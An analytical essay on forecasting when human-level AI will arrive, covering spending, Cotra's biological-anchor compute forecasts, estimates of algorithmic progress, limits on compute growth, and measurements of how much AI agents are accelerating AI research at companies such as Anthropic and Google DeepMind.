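Even if progress follows spending, that doesn't show that the spending caused it, because investors try to pay for progress before it happens. Fitzgerald's figures show how far the companies' spending now exceeds their income. The four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) was 70 per cent lower in the year to September 2026 than in the year before. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. They are spending because they expect better AI and more customers, so if progress does follow, the expectation of it will have helped to cause the spending.

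Researchers' forecasts seem to depend more on results than on budgets. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when there would be a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, although spending on AI grew a great deal in between. It then moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a different panel gave a median date of 2050 in spring 2026, assuming that AGI arrives this century. That panel's definition covered only non-physical work, so the dates aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that the huge budgets of 2025 and 2026 persuaded the panel that AGI was close.

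Comparing countries with different budgets over the same period avoids some of these problems. The AI Track reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a 23-fold difference. By March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent. This small gap is poor evidence that American companies could have made the same progress with a twentieth of the money. The investment figures leave out what the Chinese state spends, and Chinese laboratories can read American papers and study American models, which makes it much cheaper to reproduce an advance than to make it first.

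GPT-3 is a better example of money causing progress. It had largely the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters, and it could do many things that GPT-2 couldn't. Training it took much more computing power, and therefore more money. Researchers already had a method that worked better when they spent more on it. The AGI-09 participants knew of no such method, so they may have been right that $100 billion a year would have saved only a few years, at least until somebody found one.

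## Forecasts based on spending on computing power

If more compute makes AI systems more capable, as it did between GPT-2 and GPT-3, a forecaster can estimate a date for AGI without counting researchers. First they estimate how many operations it would take to train a human-level system, and how much algorithmic improvements will reduce that number each year. Then they project how many operations the richest developer could afford each year, based on its spending and how many operations a dollar buys. The forecast is the first year when the developer can afford the operations needed.

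The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early forecast of this kind in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He multiplied the brain's neurons, connections per neuron and firing rate to get an upper estimate of its computing power, 10^17 operations a second. His lower estimate, 10^14, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had based it on the retina. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Bostrom calculated that if computers doubled in speed every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

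Bostrom didn't think money could change these dates much. The US government had ordered a machine twice as fast as the record holder for $94 million, so he concluded that even massive extra funding would bring only "a very modest increase in computing power" in the short term. At that price for computing power, reaching the lower figure would have cost about $3 billion and the upper one about $3 trillion.

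This was reasonable for the world's fastest computer, whose owner was already spending about as much as anyone would. AI researchers had far less, and Bostrom thought that, depending on funding, they might need up to another decade to get comparable machines. Their budgets had a lot of room to grow. The image-recognition network of 2012 ran on two graphics cards, and ten years later OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4. Developers who start with so little can increase their compute much faster by spending more than by waiting for better chips.

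### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in a draft report in 2020. She forecast "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She had in mind a system that could do most jobs people do at a computer, which is close to human-level AGI.

Nobody knew how much compute such a system would need, so Cotra used six guesses based on biology, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.) She weighted them as follows:

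| Anchor | Compute needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain performs between birth and age 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Enough to train a network with about the brain's processing power, if it can tell within moments whether a change has helped | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, but with a longer wait for each result | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, but each result may take years | 15% |
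| Genome | Enough to train a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10% |

The last 10 per cent covered the possibility that all six were too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for 32 years (about 10^9 seconds), or 10^24 operations. Cotra expected a machine to need much more than a brain, and gave a median estimate of about 10^28. The median for the short-horizon network was about 10^31, and the evolution anchor came to about 10^41. Training GPT-3 had taken roughly 10^23 operations.

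She then projected what developers could afford. She assumed the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and the cost would double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. She also expected the price of an operation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the number of operations needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Her median date was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough, and partly because training on short tasks looked more promising.

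In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten calls the forecast's premises impressively correct but its conclusion twenty years too late. Calling the conclusion too late is itself a forecast, because people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived or is even close. The forecast's inputs are easier to check. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Alexander finds that Cotra was close on spending and on the price of compute, but that algorithms improved by 200 per cent a year rather than her figure of 30 per cent. That figure came mainly from one paper, about how much less compute developers needed to match the image-recognition network of 2012. By then that was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the savings. On hard tasks, algorithms can improve ten times faster.

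Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that a machine need not use computation the way a brain does, so the brain's total computation is a poor guide to how much the machine would need. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that estimating the compute AGI needs is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It also notes that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project praised her model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates.

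If AGI arrives earlier than Cotra forecast, it will be hard to tell which of her inputs was wrong. Her estimate of the computing power required may have been a hundred times too high, or algorithms may have improved a hundred times more than she expected. Either error would lead to the same arrival date.

### A worked example

Forecasters combine all these inputs in one quantity, effective compute:

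effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain since a base year

If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, a training run of 10^25 operations counts as 10^26 in 2020 terms. Measured this way, the requirement stays fixed while effective compute grows towards it.

Start with GPT-3's 10^23 operations in mid-2020, and suppose that actual compute grows fourfold a year, about the recent rate for the largest training runs. With Cotra's 30 per cent gain from algorithms, effective compute grows 4 × 1.3 = 5.2-fold a year. The short-horizon anchor is 100 million times GPT-3's compute, and reaching it takes

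ln(100,000,000)/ln(5.2) = 11.2 years

The table repeats this for faster algorithmic gains and for the evolution anchor:

| Algorithmic gain a year | Growth in effective compute | Reaches short-horizon anchor | Reaches evolution anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 5.2-fold | 2031 | 2045 |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 2027 | 2037 |
| 6-fold | 24-fold | 2026 | 2033 |

The evolution anchor requires ten billion times as much computation as the short-horizon anchor, but it would be reached only 7 to 14 years later. When growth is this fast, a forecaster can greatly misjudge the requirement and still get a usable date, provided the growth lasts. Cotra expected growth to slow once training runs became very expensive, which is one reason her median was so much later than most of these dates.

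### How fast algorithms improve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain from the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A single benchmark covers too short a period, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues therefore put all the models and benchmarks on one scale, much as chess ratings allow comparisons between players who have never met. They then assumed that

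C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the compute that went into training it, and b is the quality of its algorithms. The constant k measures how much extra compute helps. To estimate it, they used three families of Llama models. Meta trained each family at several sizes with the same methods, so differences within a family should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

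The range of uncertainty is very wide, from no yearly gain to a fiftyfold one. One Llama family implies a fourfold gain and another twentyfold. Most other estimates are a little lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives twofold to sixfold, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives about 3.5-fold, using a different method. All of these central figures are well above Cotra's 1.3.

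Part of the gain from better algorithms may depend on compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. Researchers who had only small computers would hardly notice the improvement. If many techniques are like this, algorithms will seem to improve more slowly once developers stop building larger models.

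#### Kaplan's account

Outsiders have to guess how much compute goes into the leading models, but on 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's own data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article mainly about how companies might limit the speed of AI development. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, relays his view that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. It also quotes his colleague Sam McCandlish as saying that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10^26 operations, and many took far fewer. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that xAI used about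 4 × 10^26 operations for Grok 3, which came out in early 2025 and was much less capable than those models.

A run of 10^26 operations would also cost only about $140 million. An H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours at $2 each. Yet Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone. Much of that went on serving customers, but experiments, reinforcement learning and producing artificial training data also use a lot of compute. Kaplan can therefore credit algorithms with most of the progress and still call compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

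Kaplan's data also weaken the case for a link between predicting text and doing useful work. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but on Anthropic's index of general capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored 137, below o1. o1's extra ability came from reinforcement learning, so a forecast based on prediction error would miss it.

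The size of training runs alone is now a weak basis for a forecast. If algorithms had improved sixfold every year since 2020, a 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations would have an effective compute of about 5 × 10^30 in 2020 terms, roughly half of Cotra's short-horizon anchor. At her 1.3-fold rate, it would be 5 × 10^26, well below even the lifetime anchor. At fiftyfold, the top of Ho and colleagues' range, it would be more than 100,000 times the short-horizon anchor. The same model could therefore be far short of the compute AGI needs or far past it. If better algorithms now produce most of the progress, a compute forecast is largely a forecast of research, which is hard to predict because it depends on when people have new ideas.

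### When spending can't keep growing

Each year, a dollar buys only about 1.3 times as many operations as the year before, so for training runs to grow fourfold a year, most of the increase has to come from bigger budgets. Budgets can't grow that fast for long. If the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 doubled every year, it would reach nearly $12 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of world economic output.

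Suppose compute grows fourfold a year from 2026 to 2030, and then spending levels off, leaving only the 1.3-fold yearly growth that comes from falling prices. Compute would grow 256-fold in the first four years, and the next 256-fold increase would take 21 years, until 2051. A forecaster who has no idea how much compute AGI needs should then think it about as likely to arrive in those four years as in the following 21. If AGI doesn't arrive before the growth slows, it may take much longer. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast posted online, separately estimates that repeating this decade's growth in training compute will take until about 2050, unless AI is a transformative commercial success by about 2029 and can pay for more.

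The supply of chips and text, as well as money, limits the size of training runs. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that by 2030 there would be enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10^29 operations, with a range of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. It estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and projected that this would grow by only 50% by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes continued exponential growth as technically feasible until around 2030, and reports that experts disagree about what happens after that.

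Large projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A developer can rent $30 million of chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build, and $300 billion of compute might require new chip factories, which take four or five. Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer projects also delay the stages that follow. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in 2025 and, at the growth rate of the time, would have reached a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI's best guess is 2035. That estimate could be far off, since construction times vary widely. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when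 one to two years is typical.

The laboratories' spending showed no sign of this slowdown by late 2026. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing only about 2.5-fold a year. A few laboratories can outgrow the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so taking a larger share can raise their combined compute at most three- to fivefold.

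Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower growth in compute would affect AI systems' abilities. They measured ability by "time horizon", a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need to do them. The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. In their model, horizons depend on effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve only as fast as researchers can run experiments, which also use compute. Slower growth in compute therefore slows algorithmic progress too, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

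They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Agents that finish month-long software tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that finish them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer for harder goals because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. Human-level AGI would require more than finishing month-long software tasks, so its delay could be longer still.

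Whitfill and colleagues' model fits limited data reasonably well, but it assumes that compute is the only limit on algorithmic progress. If compute growth dropped from fourfold to 1.3-fold a year, progress in their model would fall to about a fifth of its earlier rate. If algorithms instead kept improving threefold a year regardless of compute, effective compute would still grow at a little over half its earlier exponential rate.

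### Can researchers replace compute?

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on whether more or better researchers can make up for a lack of compute. Careful researchers might choose better experiments and run them on smaller models. But they might not be able to tell which of their ideas work without a large test.

Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity formula:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

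F is the research effort that results from combining compute K with labour L, and γ (gamma) sets how much weight compute gets. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the two have equal weight, and a laboratory gets a hundred times as much labour but no more compute:

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
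| Close to 0 | Almost none |

If σ is below 1, there is a ceiling. At 0.5, even an infinite staff could only double the effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When one input gets cheaper, a company that can easily substitute will switch to it. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought much more compute per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that substitution is easy.

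Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of operations. A useful experiment may have to be close to the size of the best current models, which grew enormously. On this measure, the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

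The two results disagree because they rest on different assumptions about whether small experiments are good enough. If researchers can learn what will work in a large model by testing small ones, cheap operations matter most, and the first estimate is more relevant. The second is more relevant if the benefits of the best techniques appear only at large scale, as in Davidson's example.

The data can't settle this, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of large experiments a company could run the same every year, when the second version is supposed to measure that number. The first estimate is also fragile, and drops to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. Some forecasters simply choose a middle value. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains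 much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This corresponds to a σ of 1, and ten times the labour alone would make progress 3.5 times as fast.

### What a national crash programme could train

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In July 2025 Berg and Ho of Epoch AI estimated how much compute such a programme could gather with ample political support. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American output at its peak, which would be about $122 billion a year in 2025. The Apollo programme's peak of 0.8 per cent would be $244 billion. Three years of spending at the Apollo rate would buy enough chips to perform about 1.2 × 10^29 operations in a 100-day training run.

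Berg and Ho also considered a government that took over most of the AI chips American companies were expected to buy, equivalent to about 27 million H100s and enough for 3 × 10^29 operations. Their final estimate was 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and about two years ahead of the existing trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027. They expected chips to be a tighter limit than power.

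The programme would have trouble using so much compute at once. Developers usually test a method at several intermediate sizes before a very large run, and a thousandfold jump leaves little time for that. A war over Taiwan might persuade a government to start the programme, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. Private budgets have also grown since then. The four big technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026 is about three times the Apollo figure, so a government would now contribute more by putting the chips under one management than by adding money.

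If today's AI systems are a workable design, the programme could bring AGI forward. Its largest run would use at least 2,000 times as much compute as most Claude models of 2026. If Ho and colleagues' formula holds far beyond the data it is based on, that would add about 1.3 points of capability, compared with the 1.05 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The same improvement would take a little over two years at the pace Ho and colleagues measured for the best models, which includes gains from both compute and algorithms.

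If the design lacks something essential, such as a way to keep learning on the job, one enormous training run could produce a much better system that still lacks it. The programme would do better to divide its compute into 2,000 runs of 10^26 operations and use them to test new ideas. But it would then need researchers with about 2,000 ideas worth testing at that size, and if a single management team chose among them, it might spend most of the runs on variations of the approach it already believed in.

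## Forecasts when AI systems do part of the research

A crash programme with enough chips for 2,000 large experiments would need fewer people to run them if AI agents did much of the work. A laboratory can run more agents instead of hiring, so its speed depends less on headcount. The same chips can run either experiments or agents. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. That is about $50,000 over 21 working days, roughly half of what Anthropic spends on an average employee each month.

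Unlike hired staff, agents can also all improve at once after a research success, and better agents speed up the work on their successors. Suppose a laboratory needs ten years of research at its old pace to reach AGI, and its speed doubles after every two years' worth of progress. The five stages take two years, one year, six months, three months and six weeks, so the laboratory finishes in just under four years. A job ten times as large would also take just under four years, because each further stage takes half as long as the one before.

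But ideas may get harder to find, so that each doubling of speed needs twice as much progress as the one before: two years' worth at the original speed, then four, then eight. Every doubling then takes two years, and the ten-year job takes five. The two laboratories advance at the same speed for the first three years, but the one where ideas don't get harder to find reaches AGI late in the fourth, more than a year before the other. Even accurate measurements of today's speed-up therefore can't settle the date by themselves.

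### What AI speeds up

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how many times faster people work, or research advances, with AI's help. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. The word covers several different things.

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher works at most twice as fast. AI agents that launch training runs and repair crashes can speed up experiments too, though a run that needs a week on the available chips still takes a week. Choosing better experiments saves chips as well as time. A researcher who learns from one run what others learn from three needs only a third as much computing power. Forecasters need to estimate how much AI speeds up overall progress, which also depends on how fast the company's compute grows.

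Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, doesn't think this means eight times as much research, but calculates from it that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa argues that the amount of code couldn't have risen eightfold if the half of the job that isn't coding had strictly limited how much code people could use. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling. A reader of Kwa's note suggested instead that people can now test more product ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before.

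#### Self-reports and finished tasks

People's estimates of how much AI helps them depend on the question. In a METR (2026) survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers put the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. METR saw tentative reasons to think even these answers were too high. METR (2026) also criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and thought the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk.

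By early 2026, METR was struggling to run an experiment that should have been more reliable, comparing developers working with and without AI. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). Those who remained probably gained less from AI than those who left, so the measured uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 is probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

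OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

These success rates cover the tasks researchers chose to delegate. The rate rises if researchers learn which jobs suit agents, even when the agents stay the same, and it understates improvement if researchers give better agents harder jobs. In OpenAI's earlier data, which ran to August, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, and the success charts left out uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025,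 but they also had more compute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents still rarely did high-level planning.

#### Choosing better experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested experimental judgement separately from coding. They gave each model eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model described an experiment in words, a separate coding agent ran it on a single H100 chip, and the model used the results to plan the next one. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of chip time.

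They also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent and had the same budget but could not use AI to plan experiments. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model got a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average cost was $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

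The final scores improved much more slowly. Measured against the experts' results, they doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The rapid progress has therefore been in reaching a good result with little compute, rather than in surpassing it. That would help a laboratory short of chips a lot, but it would matter less than higher final scores to one that needs results nobody has reached.

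The problems were also unusual in that every attempt got a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure. They also checked 540 of the models' official submissions for original ideas, and none had a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either. Forty hours of chip time on a set problem is a poor test of whether a person or a model could invent something as important as the transformer.

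The test also doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on, where models look weaker. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent agreement among the researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both papers measure how closely models match other people's choices rather than how good the models' choices are, so an excellent proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it can't, based on early evidence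 from an Epoch AI test called InnovationEval.

### How much faster is overall progress?

METR made the most direct attempt to measure this at a leading company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

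METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had sped up by a factor of about two, and it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

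An acceleration could have causes other than AI. In May, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) suggested that a one-off jump in training compute might explain the apparent change. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

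Outsiders can't check that guess. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions also covered the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR's view deserves some weight, because it saw far more than anyone else outside the company and had every reason to protect its reputation, but a forecaster who relies on the 80 per cent is trusting METR's judgement rather than public data.

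Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In August it described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic had made a doubling the threshold for an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold.

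#### From progress back to labour

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra, who made the biological-anchors forecast, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. Doubling that pace means 24-fold growth every six months, or 576-fold a year. If compute still grows only fourfold, algorithms have to improve 144-fold, which is about 2.8 times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's own assumptions give a factor of 2.5 to 3, and she uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

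Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally and the supply of compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, so a two- to threefold improvement needs four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour now has to rise roughly tenfold. She describes this as each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have got the same effect by hiring more people, however many it hired.

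Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve, which fits Cotra's figure surprisingly well. The match is weak evidence, though, because METR distrusts self-reports and Cotra's figure depends heavily on how easily labour can replace experiments. If labour can't replace them at all, the acceleration must have come from something else, such as a better choice of experiments.

#### Google DeepMind's steady line

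Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the laboratory attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

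The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, despite seeming contradictory, if each advance is harder than the last. A laboratory would then need more research labour just to keep its index rising steadily, and AI may now supply the increase. Progress would depend on AI without being any faster than before. Alternatively, the situation may have changed within a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have given a more flattering account because the interview was about new products.

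Google DeepMind's October report shows that a company can hand over most of its coding to AI agents without a measurable change in the pace of progress. Anthropic may be using its agents better, or it may have had a good year for other reasons, and we can't tell which by comparing two companies that use different indexes.

### The AI Futures Project's August model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses measurements like these to predict dates. In August 2026 it forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is well short of human-level AGI, but the group expects it to speed up research toward it.

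The group had previously relied on METR's time horizons, the length of the software tasks that agents can finish. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate the coding uplift. Their simplest model assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. (They subtract one because an uplift of 1 means no help.) If U₀ is the uplift now, U₁ is the uplift at full coding automation and D is the doubling time, then

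time remaining = D × log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at full automation, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. Growth from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

Changing one input at a time gives:

| Changed input | Automated Coder arrives |
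|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Full automation means an uplift of 10 | December 2027 |
| Full automation means an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | March 2030 |

Changing the value at full automation from 20 to 32, the figure in Lifland and colleagues' more detailed model, adds less than four months. A low value for the present uplift matters more. Kokotajlo regards 1.04, the bottom of METR's experimental range, as roughly a lower bound, and using it would delay the date by almost two years. He chose 2 as a compromise between that experiment, a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their coding uplift at 4, and a private estimate of 1.7 for research labour as a whole.

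The doubling time multiplies everything else in the forecast, and the evidence for it is weak. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model was above the company's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. If staff always report twice the true gain, the doubling time stays the same and the Automated Coder arrives only five months later. But if they have become more enthusiastic as the tools became fashionable, some of the reported growth isn't real.

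The larger assumption is that the trend continues for more than four further doublings. Coding tasks that agents can't yet do may be much harder than the ones they can do, which would slow the growth. In the detailed model, growth can speed up instead, as AI helps with the research and takes over a rising share of tasks.

Kokotajlo's overall forecast was earlier than the simple model's, with a median of November 2027 and an 80 per cent range from January 2027 to April 2030. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029. Eli Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a 10 per cent chance of October 2070 or later. All three helped to build the same model, so most of their disagreement comes from judgements they had to make themselves.

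#### From coding to research

After coding is automated, the group's forecasts depend mainly on how fast AI gets better at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's estimate of this rate in the model with their own measurement. Better judgement alone then made each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last in 88 per cent of simulations, up from 51 per cent. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill on small, tidy problems and skill in running a frontier laboratory grow at the same rate.

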